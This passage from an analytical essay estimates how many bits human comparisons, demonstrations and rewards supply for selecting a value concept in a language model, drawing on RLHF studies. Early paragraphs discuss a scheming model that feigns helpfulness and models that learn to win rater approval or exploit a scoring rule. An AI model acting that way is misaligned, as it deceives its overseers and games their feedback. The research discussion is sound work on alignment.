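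Byrnes thought that goals were still a problem under the corrected count. Writing a specific goal such as helpfulness into a program takes more bits than letting the program take its goal from whatever happens to be in memory. Once an AI understands its training well enough to scheme, feedback no longer helps to single out the intended goal, because acting helpful is a good strategy for almost any goal. Every concept on the list is then a possible goal that fits all the feedback. This argument depends on the AI already being able to plan and deceive, and Byrnes was not sure it was a good way to think about the language models of the time.

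Another commenter pointed to an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an AI on a video game in which a coin always sat at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to go right rather than to the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training games fixed the problem. Countless odd rules would also have fitted the new data, but the AI learned the intended one. The researchers could do this because they knew that "go right" was the rival rule to exclude, and they could create levels where it failed. They also had a score that depended on the coin itself. Raters who judge a persuasive answer have only their own approval to go on, and "win the raters' approval" is the rival rule they would need to exclude.

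Belrose and Pope also question whether rival concepts are real. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection could not make frogs aim at flies rather than at small black dots, because in the wild both habits catch the same flies. Belrose and Pope think this looks like a problem only to people who imagine a precise goal hidden inside the frog. In their view, goals are ways of describing behaviour, and training only needs to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. But they accept that different goals imply different behaviour in some possible situation. For example, a frog that aims at small black dots will snap at a black pellet, while one that aims at flies will not. Belrose and Pope leave open which learned patterns will determine behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

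Belrose and Pope's essay also raises a problem for optimists about control. To show that an AI with an internal objective need not scheme to achieve it, they imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes many operation plans and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, the chosen plan might have staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. A value concept could be exploited in the same way. Even if developers picked out the right direction in a model, searching for the outputs that scored highest along it might produce outputs that exploit flaws in the score.

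The 30-bit figure also rests on the principle of indifference. If we can't infer which goal training will find from the number of bad goals, we can't infer how much feedback will find the right concept from the number of concepts in a model. For addition, the count that assumed equal priors was about 100,000 times too high. For values, it could be wrong in either direction. Belrose and Pope would expect the prior to help, because they think deep learning would not be economically useful unless it strongly favoured networks that generalise the way people want. But a network learning addition is trained on correct answers, whereas the training label in RLHF is a rater's opinion, so a network that generalises very well may still have learned the rival concept.

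## How much information pairwise comparisons carry

The optimists' fourth premise is that human feedback supplies more information than is needed to select a concept. The amount supplied is easier to estimate than the amount needed, because researchers often publish how many comparisons they collected and how often their raters agreed. With typical raters, a comparison carries about a third of a bit, so a dataset of 100,000 comparisons carries at most about 36,000 bits, some of which are about formatting.

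### The ceiling for comparisons and rankings

A comparison in which the rater only picks the better of two outputs carries at most 1 bit. A finer scale allows more. The eight-point scale used for early versions of Claude allowed up to log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, which Lambert also describes, allows up to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits. A reward model trained only on which output won can use at most 1 bit of a rating on either scale.

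Raters sometimes rank several outputs at once, as they did for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*). K outputs can be ordered in K! = K × (K − 1) × … × 1 ways, so a full ranking carries at most log₂(K!) bits. For four outputs, that is log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits.

A ranking of four outputs can also be split into six pairwise comparisons, which together carry fewer than 6 bits because some answers help predict others. Take three outputs, with every order equally likely. Learning that A beats B gives 1 bit. B is now more likely to be one of the weaker outputs, so C beats B two times in three, and that comparison carries only 0.92 bits. If B beats C, then A must beat C, and comparing A with C carries nothing. If C beats B, A and C are equally likely to win, and comparing them carries 1 bit. The third comparison therefore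 carries 0.67 bits on average, and the three comparisons add up to 2.58 bits, which is log₂ 6.

The gap between the number of pairs and the bits they carry grows with longer rankings. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairs but carries at most 18.5 bits, about half a bit per pair. Errors in the pairs are also correlated, because a rater who misreads one output may misplace it against all the others.

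### Why agreement is not accuracy

Suppose a rater picks the better output with probability p and otherwise errs at random. Each comparison then carries at most

1 − H(p) bits,

where H(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. This is the channel capacity of the rater. The difficulty is finding p, because there is no answer key for most of the questions people put to raters. Researchers usually report how often two raters agree instead. Shen and colleagues cite agreement of 73% for InstructGPT and 76% for an earlier OpenAI project on summarising text.

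It is tempting to put 73% into the formula as p, which gives 0.16 bits. But two raters can disagree when only one of them is wrong, so the rate of disagreement reflects the mistakes of both. If they err independently around one true answer, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

Solving for p gives p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2. At 73% agreement, p is about 0.84 and a comparison carries about 0.36 bits, more than twice the first figure.

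Two recent studies show how much the information in a comparison depends on the task. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who judged which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed with each other only 56% of the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants chose between chatbot responses and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The formula also applies to these repeated choices if a person's mistakes on the two occasions are independent, but the result is approximate because participants could also answer "about the same".

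| Task | Agreement | Implied p | Bits per comparison | Bits if agreement is taken for p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 76% | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| InstructGPT | 73% | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Same person, three days later | 68% | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Persuasive arguments | 56% | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Comparisons between responses that seem nearly equal carry less information. When participants in the repeat test had first called one response only slightly better, they preferred it again 58.6% of the time, which corresponds to about 0.13 bits.

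The correction assumes that raters make mistakes independently and that all pairs are equally hard, and neither assumption may hold. If raters share mistakes, such as trusting a confident tone, their agreement overstates their accuracy. If pairs differ in difficulty, the same agreement rate can carry a different amount of information. For example, raters would still agree 73% of the time if the better output were obvious in 46% of pairs and they guessed on the rest. A learner would then get an average of 0.46 bits per comparison if it could tell which pairs were obvious, but only 0.16 if it couldn't. 0.36 is therefore a reasonable middle estimate.

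Many papers report agreement as kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. With two equally common answers, 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46. Converting between the two is harder when raters have more than two labels or when kappa is weighted by the size of the disagreement. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.52 for comparisons of dementia care responses, where three raters per item chose among three labels. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports 0.268 and 0.389 for two general datasets, using a version that penalises large disagreements more heavily.

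Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report 0.890 on that same version of kappa for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset from the chip company Nvidia. They had three to five people rate each pair, kept the three ratings that agreed best, and dropped pairs where even those differed widely. They attribute the high score partly to this filtering, along with strict recruitment and quality control. Their kappa therefore describes agreement in the cleaned dataset and is a weaker guide to how often a new rater would be right.

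### When raters want different things

Raters may disagree because they want different things, although the discussion so far has counted disagreement as error. Lambert lists whether disagreement is noise or signal among the open questions about preference data.

Suppose nobody makes mistakes, but on every pair 84% of people prefer one output and 16% prefer the other. Two randomly chosen raters still agree about 73% of the time, and an answer still carries 0.36 bits about what the majority prefers. The remaining 0.64 bits of each one-bit answer, which were noise before, are now information about whether this rater sides with the majority on this pair.

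This does not change the count if the target is what most people prefer. It matters if the target is what each user values, because averaging the answers discards that information. Asking more people about the same pair would reveal the majority's preference more reliably, but it would not settle whether that preference is the right target.

Some disagreement between people reflects real differences in their preferences. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, asking them to choose among chatbot responses selected to reflect different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. Preferences varied widely within every country. But in the repeat test, individual participants often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Ten participants are too few to show how much disagreement in other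 datasets is error, though repeating questions is a way to find out.

### Budgets for real datasets

The table gives estimated information budgets for four datasets, based on 0.36 bits per comparison, or 0.42 for the summaries. In 2022, Anthropic released HH-RLHF, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness. Zhang and colleagues collected Community Alignment, in which people pick the best of four responses.

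| Dataset | Human judgements | Ceiling in bits | Estimate in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries (2020) | 64,000 pairs | 64,000 | 27,000 |
| HH-RLHF (2022) | 169,352 comparisons | 169,000 | 61,000 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | 40,476 pairs, three ratings kept for each | 40,000 | 29,000 |
| Community Alignment (2025) | 233,319 choices among four | 467,000 | 84,000 or more |

Only the first estimate uses an agreement rate from the dataset itself. The others use InstructGPT's 73%, so they only approximate the amount of information. HH-RLHF has one rater per prompt, so agreement between raters can't be measured from it.

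Each choice in Community Alignment can carry at most 2 bits because there are four options. The estimate treats each choice as a single comparison, although choosing one response over three others should carry more information.

Rating the same pair again adds less information than rating a new pair. In HelpSteer3-Preference, three independent raters with p = 0.84 together supply 0.71 bits about which of two outputs is better, but they would supply 1.09 bits if each rated a different pair. The ceiling and estimate for this dataset cover only which output wins, not how strongly raters prefer it. They also slightly overstate how much information the reward model receives, because Wang and colleagues leave out pairs whose average rating is a tie.

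Shen and colleagues cite Meta's finding for Llama 2 that reward models were still improving at 2.9 million examples, which would carry about a million bits at the same rate of 0.36 bits per pair. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a collection of 40 million pairs, 26 million of them curated. The curated pairs would carry over 9 million bits at that rate, but language models guided by human judgements helped to curate them. A model's label can contain no more information about people than the model got from its training and from that guidance, so labelling another million pairs this way does not add a million new human judgements.

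Multiplying by the number of comparisons also overstates the information in a dataset, because many comparisons repeat what others have already shown. On the OpenAI summaries, doubling the dataset raised the reward model's accuracy by only 1.1%. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, the content of the comparisons mattered more than their number. Reward models trained on 10,000 examples from one dataset could do better on a general benchmark than those trained on 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

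Another experiment randomly reversed 30% of the labels in four datasets. If the original raters were right 84% of the time, this would cut the information per label from 0.36 to 0.05 bits. The reward models still kept more than 90% of their peak accuracy in 13 of 16 tests. The original labels seem to have contained more information than the models needed, at least for predicting similar labels, and the noise mostly made the models less confident.

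In the worst result, one model kept 79% of its peak accuracy, which is less reassuring than it looks because guessing is right half the time. If its peak was 70%, it fell to about 55%. Random reversals also average out over many comparisons, unlike mistakes that raters share.

### Choosing comparisons the model cannot predict

A comparison tells a learner less if it can already predict the answer. For a rater who is right with probability p, the information about which output is better is

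H(predicted choice) − H(p),

or the uncertainty about the rater's choice minus the part that comes from the rater's own noise. With p = 0.84, a learner that has no idea which output is better gets 0.36 bits. If it is already 90% sure, it expects the rater to confirm its view 77% of the time and gets 0.14 bits. At 99% sure, it gets 0.016.

In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), three language models matched human choices about 70% of the time without seeing any of the dataset's labels. If the raters were as accurate as InstructGPT's, a human label would add only about a quarter of a bit to the model's prediction, and pretraining would already have supplied roughly a third of the information the comparison could provide. This fits the optimists' view that models start with some information about what people prefer. It also means that the budgets above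 overstate how much is new to the model.

Developers can get more information from each comparison by asking about pairs where the model has something to learn. But *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) points out that most RLHF systems collect their comparisons once, from fixed models, and so cannot adapt the questions to what they have learned.

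Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested an adaptive method in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. For each prompt, their language model writes sixteen responses. A reward model with 100 slightly different versions of its final layers predicts which response would win in every pair. The system asks a rater to compare the pair on which these predictions vary most. If all 100 versions give each response a 50% chance of winning, the rater's choice is uncertain but there may be little to learn from it. If some versions give one response a 10% chance and others give it 90%, the rater's choice will show which versions are wrong.

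One of their prompts asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." A choice between the first two could reveal at most a preference for one wording over the other.

With this method, fewer than 20,000 comparisons matched ordinary RLHF on 200,000. Each comparison carries at most 1 bit, so the smaller set carried at most 20,000 bits, and ordinary RLHF used at least ten comparisons for every bit the result required. Asghari and colleagues also project that a million comparisons would match a billion, but this extrapolates far beyond their data.

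Some of the gain came from updating the language model continuously as answers arrived, rather than from choosing better pairs. The raters were also simulated by a larger language model, fitted to real human feedback, which was also used to evaluate the results. This model had a single scoring rule, so the experiment did not test what happens when raters hold different values.

Choosing pairs just because they look different is less effective. When Shen and colleagues trained reward models on pairs of dissimilar responses, the smallest model often improved, but models with a billion or more parameters did about as well when trained on random pairs.

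### What the bits are about

A comparison can reveal a preference only if the two outputs differ in the relevant way, and Zhang and colleagues found that they often don't. When they sampled four answers to an everyday question from the same model, on average only 15% of the sets included an answer that reflected traditional values. Asking one model for four answers with diverse values raised the share to 60%.

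They then used a language model as the rater and had it always favour particular values. Fine-tuning on ordinary sets of answers hardly shifted models towards those values. After fine-tuning on the more varied sets, the models' answers reflected the values better than the original models' answers did in about 70–90% of comparisons. The rater was equally consistent in both cases, but the answers in the ordinary sets differed little on those values.

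In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) studied what the comparisons in seven existing datasets reveal, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. For each pair of responses, they took the difference between the two embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that summarises each difference with a few active features, in this case about four out of 32. A language model described each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", and the researchers measured how well each one predicted the raters' choices, holding length constant.

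These features captured on average 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. The share was 93% on LMArena, a public site where users compare chatbots, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. The next table gives some of the effects, including one from PRISM, a dataset with many conversations about contested topics.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
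| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Direct, on-topic answer | +36 |
| Community Alignment | Paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
| HH-RLHF | Helps with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |

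Raters consistently rewarded direct answers and structured formatting. Movva and colleagues do not calculate what share of the total signal concerns style, but their figures for LMArena allow a rough comparison. The more heavily formatted response wins about 59.5% of the time, 19 points more often than the other response, so knowing which response has more formatting provides 0.026 bits about the user's choice. This feature appears in 45% of pairs, so it provides an average of 0.012 bits per comparison. Refusals have a stronger effect but appear in only 16% of pairs, so they provide about as much information on average, 0.011 bits per comparison.

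The effect is larger in Community Alignment. When one response uses paragraphs and the other uses bullet points, that difference alone provides 0.17 bits of information about which response the rater chooses, nearly half of what a whole comparison carries at InstructGPT's level of agreement. Raters also differ most on this feature, with an estimated 18% preferring paragraphs. Some disagreement between raters is therefore about layout rather than anything most people would call a value.

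In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), by contrast, only 5.9% of raters' written reasons mentioned stylistic factors, while 90.1% mentioned factors close to the qualities raters were told to assess, such as helpfulness and correctness. The instructions may have kept style from influencing raters, or it may have influenced them without their noticing. The two studies used different datasets, so comparing them does not show which happened.

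Comparisons also carry information about ethics. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a feature for privacy, respect and responsible communication that rises with human preference. But datasets can disagree about ethics. HH-RLHF raters favoured responses that refused unethical requests, while LMArena users voted against refusals, often in favour of harmful content. Adding together the bits from both datasets would overstate how much they reveal about any single set of values.

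The same choices can also teach a reward model something that raters did not mean. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability won 34 percentage points less often. Movva and colleagues think this is because sustainability was irrelevant to the questions, such as one asking what to wear to a formal event. But a reward model could learn to give sustainability lower scores even where it is relevant.

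Correcting the right labels can have a large effect. Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 LMArena labels where users had most clearly favoured a harmful answer over a refusal. The reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%), with no measurable loss in its other abilities. Those 1,000 corrections carried at most 1,000 bits, but the researchers had first worked out which preference to correct.

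## How much information demonstrations and rewards carry

Besides making pairwise comparisons, people can teach a model what they want by writing demonstrations, which are good answers for the model to imitate, or by setting it tasks and rewarding success. Demonstrations supply information at every token, so a thousand of them can contain more bits than a million comparisons, though most of those bits concern wording. A pass/fail reward supplies at most 1 bit per attempt, yet training on such rewards can improve a model a great deal.

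### Bits per token in a demonstration

A model trains on a demonstration by predicting each token from the ones before it. Training then adjusts the model to give the actual token a higher probability. The more surprising the token was, the more information it supplied.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates how much information each token carries in pretraining, the initial training on vast amounts of text. GPT-3 and GPT-4 choose each token from a list of 50,000 to 100,000, so identifying one with no other information takes about 16 bits. Accounting for how common each token is cuts this to about 11. A well-trained model can also use the context, which Ord estimates leaves about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

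He checks this against GPT-4, which he estimates has a trillion parameters, takes up about 30 trillion bits of storage and was trained on 10 trillion tokens, giving 3 bits of storage per token. But storage is only an upper limit on what a network has learned. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and others at the AI company Thinking Machines, cites research in which networks stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate GPT-4 could hold only 0.2 bits per token, so the check gives little support to the figure of 3. Thinking Machines estimates the surprise in typical language-model datasets at around 1 bit per token.

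A thousand human-written demonstrations of 500 tokens each would carry 1.5 million bits at 3 bits per token, or 500,000 bits at 1 bit per token. A million comparisons would carry about 360,000 bits at InstructGPT's level of agreement.

Most of the bits in a demonstration are about wording. Suppose a user asks whether to lend money to a brother who gambles, and the demonstrator suggests paying the brother's rent directly instead. Someone who knew the demonstrator's values might predict that advice, but not whether the reply opens with sympathy or a question, or which synonyms it uses. The reply's information about values is how much less surprising it is to someone who knows them. If the reply carries 1,500 bits for a reader who does not know the values and 1,490 for one who does, 10 of its bits are about values. The 1,490 figure is invented, and nobody has measured the real one. At 10 bits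 each, the 1,000 demonstrations would carry at most 10,000 bits about values, and fewer if they repeat each other.

Training can't separate those 10 bits from the rest. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* that nothing in a demonstration marks which of its features matter for the task, so training has to treat every token as equally informative. A model trained on the replies about money therefore learns the demonstrators' favourite openings along with their advice.

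### One reward per attempt

In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task. Each attempt, called an episode, may run to many thousands of tokens before the model receives a reward.

Ord bases his estimate for reasoning models on DeepSeek-R1, which used about 12,000 tokens on each problem from a maths competition. A later version used about 23,000. If an episode has 10,000 tokens and ends in a pass or a fail, the reward supplies at most 0.0001 bits per token. He guessed in late 2025 that an episode would need about a million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour or two.

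| What the model learns from | Tokens | Bits | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A demonstration | 500 | 500 to 1,500 | 1 to 3 |
| A comparison of two 500-token answers | 1,000 | 0.36 | 0.00036 |
| A pass/fail reward for a maths solution | 10,000 | at most 1 | at most 0.0001 |
| A pass/fail reward for a long software task | 1,000,000 | at most 1 | at most 0.000001 |

Giving partial credit raises the limit. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could carry 32 bits in principle, but Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits.

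Thinking Machines explains why a longer episode doesn't carry more information. Language models are usually trained on rewards with policy-gradient methods, which make successful attempts more likely and unsuccessful ones less likely. Each update multiplies two quantities. One is the change to the parameters that would make the attempt more likely, which depends only on the attempt and the current model. The other is the advantage, which is how far the attempt's reward was above or below the average for other attempts at the same problem. Only the advantage depends on what the developers chose to reward, so if it can take B different values, the update carries at most log₂ B bits about that choice, however many tokens the attempt contains.

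This limits how much a model can learn from rewards over a whole training run. Thinking Machines trained a model on about 10,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, with 32 attempts at each. At 1 bit per attempt, the model absorbed at most about 320,000 bits. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question. That is 5.3 million attempts, and so at most 5.3 million bits.

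To test the argument, Thinking Machines used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, the smallest version trains 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. If rewards supply few bits, even this version should have room for them, and it learned maths from rewards as well as a model with all its parameters trained. When the researchers used large sets of demonstrations instead, the smaller versions learned more slowly after a certain number of steps, and the smallest slowed first, as one would expect if the number of bits grows with the number of tokens.

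The maths result is a weak test of the exact figure, because the smallest LoRA had 3 million parameters, nearly ten for every bit the rewards could supply. Other researchers have since succeeded with far smaller updates. Thinking Machines warns that the limit of about 1 bit may apply only to policy-gradient methods. A method that also trained the model to predict the consequences of its actions could learn more from each episode. The figure for demonstrations is an upper limit too, because it measures the bits needed to memorise a text, and learning something general from it should take fewer.

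### When success is rare

A pass/fail reward carries a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds with probability p, the reward carries H(p) bits on average, as with the biased coin. If the model nearly always fails, it learns little from another failure.

Demonstrations, by contrast, teach the model most where it is weakest. If a question has a single correct answer, one token long, and the model would give that answer with probability p, showing it the answer supplies −log₂ p bits, which grows as p falls.

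| Chance that the model succeeds | Average bits from a pass/fail reward | Bits from seeing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0002 | 16.6 |

The last row describes an untrained model that picks at random from 100,000 tokens. It would need an average of about 100,000 attempts to get its first reward. Pretraining makes reward training practical because it raises the chance of success before the first reward arrives.

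A model can have an average success rate of 50% and still get no information from its rewards. Suppose it always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half. All the attempts at any one problem then get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. The totals of 320,000 and 5.3 million bits assume that the model has a 50% chance of solving each problem. If it had succeeded 90% of the time on each MATH problem, the rewards would have carried only about 150,000 bits.

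The same limit applies to behaviour that people value. If a model never admits a mistake, raters cannot reward it for admitting one. But a person can write an example of such an admission, and once the model sometimes imitates it, rewards can make such admissions more common.

### Why a few bits can change so much

Training on rewards has made models much better at maths and programming, even though it supplies so little information. This is partly because the few bits in a reward are about whether an attempt succeeded, while most of the bits in a demonstration are about other things.

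The reasoning in Morris and colleagues shows how training on rewards separates useful features from irrelevant ones without anyone telling the model which is which. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each of many problems. Some attempts open with "First" and others with "Let's", and some end by checking the result. If checking helps, it appears more often in the successful attempts, so training makes it more common. The opening word appears equally often in successes and failures, so training raises its probability about as often as it lowers it, and the changes cancel over many problems. By contrast, training on a demonstration that opens with "First" and ends with a check teaches the model both.

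The other part of the explanation is that a pretrained model needs only a small change. Its training data included many worked solutions, and it already checks its results some of the time, so rewards only have to make checking more frequent. Bridgewater's *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) fits this account. Researchers at the investment firm compressed the change that reward training made to a four-billion-parameter model into a few kilobytes. Rewards alone could not teach a model English, because that would take far more bits than they supply.

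This supports the optimists' claim that selecting something a model has already learned can take little feedback. It also means that adding up bits from different kinds of feedback is misleading, because a comparison that carries a third of a bit may reveal more about what people value than a demonstration that carries 1,500 bits.

However, the explanation assumes that the reward measures exactly what the developers want. In maths this is nearly true, because a program compares the model's final answer with the known one. Values have no answer key, so the reward carries information about what raters approve of. Averaging over many attempts still cancels the effect of the opening word, but it keeps the effect of anything that reliably wins approval, whether or not it makes the answer better.

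A small bias can have a large effect over a long training run. Suppose half of a model's answers sound confident and half sound hesitant, and raters approve of 60% of the confident ones and 50% of the hesitant ones, though both kinds are equally good. Each rating then provides, on average, about 0.007 bits of evidence that confidence affects approval. Even if the hypothesis that confidence makes no difference starts with a 30-bit advantage, about 4,100 ratings would erase it. A run with 320,000 ratings would provide about 2,300 bits of evidence that confidence raises approval.

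Most rewards in RLHF come from a reward model. Its scores, like a language model's labels, add no new human judgements. Five million scores from a reward model fitted to 100,000 comparisons carry at most the roughly 36,000 bits in those comparisons, plus whatever information about people the model gained from pretraining.

Ord explains the success of reward training differently. He suspects it makes a model much better at the tasks it trains on but does little for others. When the AI company DeepMind trained agents with rewards to play Atari video games, training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining covers every topic people write about, so it tends to improve a model on many subjects at once. If Ord is right, rewarding good behaviour in a few areas might not make a model behave well in the rest. The experiment in which training on flawed code led to many kinds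 of bad behaviour suggests that narrow training can have broad effects, but that experiment used examples instead of rewards.

### How many demonstrations are enough

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts demonstrations instead of bits. It argues that an AI can learn human values only if they have few dimensions, and that they do because evolution had to control human motivation through a few simple signals. According to the post, learning values with 1,000 dimensions would take at least 20 billion demonstrations, while 10 dimensions would take about 200 times fewer. The post expresses confidence in the direction of this argument but not in the numbers.

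The formula comes from *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004). Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring someone's goals from their actions. In the paper, an expert demonstrates a task such as driving. Each moment is described by k known features, such as which lane the car is in and whether it has hit another car. The expert's reward is a weighted sum of these features, with weights that the learner isn't given. The learner discounts future rewards, so a reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t of its value. With γ = 0.99, this gives a planning horizon of about 100 steps.

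The learner does not need to find the weights. It uses the demonstrations to estimate the expert's average discounted total for each feature, then looks for a way of driving with nearly the same totals. If it succeeds, it will do nearly as well as the expert whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng prove that its reward will fall short of the expert's by no more than ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

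m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ).

The factor k appears because small errors in many totals can add up. To keep the combined error below the limit, the proof requires each total's error to shrink in proportion to 1/√k. Sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so m has to grow in proportion to k. The logarithm accounts for the chance that at least one of the k estimates is badly off.

The post sets ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99. With 1,000 features, the formula gives 21.2 billion demonstrations (2 billion × ln 40,000). With 10 features, it gives 120 million (20 million × ln 400), which is 177 times fewer. Both results match the post's figures.

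But the theorem states only that this many demonstrations "suffices", so far fewer might be enough. The post quotes this wording in a footnote, while its main text treats the number as a minimum and concludes that if people need that many samples, "we are doomed".

Abbeel and Ng's experiments needed far fewer demonstrations than the formula gives. In one, a simulated agent moved around a grid of 64 regions, some of which gave rewards. Each region was a feature, and γ was 0.99. With the post's values of ε and δ, the formula gives about a billion demonstrations, but the learner approached the expert's performance after a few. In another, one of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, including hitting as many other cars as possible. The learner picked up each general style from one demonstration.

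The post's tolerance of ε = 0.1 is also stricter than the stated 10%. The value ε is an amount of total reward, which can be as high as 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the learner may lose only 0.1% of the maximum. A tolerance of 10% would be ε = 10, which would reduce the number of demonstrations by a factor of 10,000.

A later proof removes most of the effect of the number of features. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), show that a different algorithm needs no more than

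m ≥ 2 / (ε′(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

demonstrations, where ε′ is a third of ε if there are no other sources of error. The factor k in front has gone, and only the logarithm still depends on the number of features. They believe the same analysis applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

| Bound and tolerance | 1,000 features | 10 features | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng, 0.1% | 21.2 billion | 120 million | 177 |
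| Abbeel and Ng, 10% | 2.1 million | 12,000 | 177 |
| Syed and Schapire, 0.1% | 191 million | 108 million | 1.8 |
| Syed and Schapire, 10% | 19,000 | 11,000 | 1.8 |

Syed and Schapire's bound for a million features, with a tolerance of 10%, is about 32,000 demonstrations. The bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, like the number of bits needed to pick an entry from a dictionary. It therefore gives no reason to think that an AI can learn human values only if they have few dimensions.

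The post suggests a way to test whether values do have few dimensions. If they have about 10, predictions of people's choices should improve quickly over the first 150 or so comparisons about values and much more slowly after that. Meta's reward models were still improving at 2.9 million examples, but they were also learning what makes an answer correct or well written, so their improvement doesn't settle the question.

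Both proofs assume that the list of features includes nearly everything that matters to the expert and that the learner can recognise each feature when it occurs, so the smaller numbers do not show that learning values is easy. For human values, the learner would already need the right concepts, which the optimists expect pretraining to provide.

The proofs also guarantee only that the learner will do about as well as the expert in the same environment. Abbeel and Ng note that their algorithm may never recover the expert's actual reward function. Syed and Schapire point out that a learner that matches the expert's totals will also do almost as badly as the expert. If someone values safety but habitually drives too close to the car in front, the learner will drive too close as well and still meet the guarantee.

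## How many bits it takes to pick out a concept inside a model

The optimists' third premise is that selecting a concept takes far less information than specifying it from scratch. How much it takes depends on the set of candidates. If the value concept is one entry in a list of 34 million, picking it out takes 25 bits, which typical raters could supply in as few as 63 comparisons. If it could be any direction in a model's activations, stored at full precision, picking it out takes about 65,000 bits, or 170,000 comparisons. Both estimates assume that all candidates are equally likely, which training does not guarantee.

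### From one feature to any direction

A feature dictionary is the closest thing to a list of a model's concepts. Researchers make one with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Movva and colleagues used to summarise differences between responses. The autoencoder learns many directions, called features, and rebuilds each list of activations by adding up a few of them. Many features respond to something a person can recognise. In 2024, Anthropic built a dictionary of about 34 million features for one of its Claude models. Picking one feature from it takes log₂ 34,000,000 ≈ 25 bits.

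This count assumes that one of the features is the value concept. Human values may instead be spread over several entries, such as kindness, fairness and health. The commenter who thought that values only need primacy, beren, expects a capable AI to pursue a learned function of the concepts in its own model of the world, and such a function could draw on many of them. Naming ten features one after another takes 250 bits. But their order doesn't matter, and ten features have 10! possible orders, so log₂ 10! ≈ 22 of those bits are unnecessary:

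log₂ (34 million choose 10) ≈ 250 − 22 = 228 bits.

The features also need weights, because people care about some things more than others. Allowing 16 possible weights adds 4 bits per feature and brings the total to 268 bits. A hundred weighted features take about 2,400 bits.

These counts still assume that the dictionary contains the right pieces. Without that assumption, every direction in activation space is a candidate, and training could in principle set the last layer of a reward model to any of them. In a model with 4,096-entry activation vectors, storing a direction at 16 bits per entry takes 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits.

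A direction near the target might work just as well, and specifying one takes fewer bits. If a random direction has a 1 in 2^k chance of landing close enough to the target, picking one that close takes about k bits. In 4,096 dimensions, getting within 26 degrees takes about 4,900 bits. If the differences between paired outputs are spread evenly over all directions, a reward model whose direction is 26 degrees off would rank one pair in seven incorrectly. Cutting that to one pair in a hundred means getting within 1.8 degrees, which takes about 20,000 bits. Nobody knows how much error is acceptable for human values.

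### How the dictionary affects the count

The 25-bit figure depends on the dictionary as well as the model. Researchers choose a dictionary's size before they train it, and a million entries would have given 20 bits. They also train the autoencoder to rebuild activations from only a few features, and those features may not be the units the model computes with.

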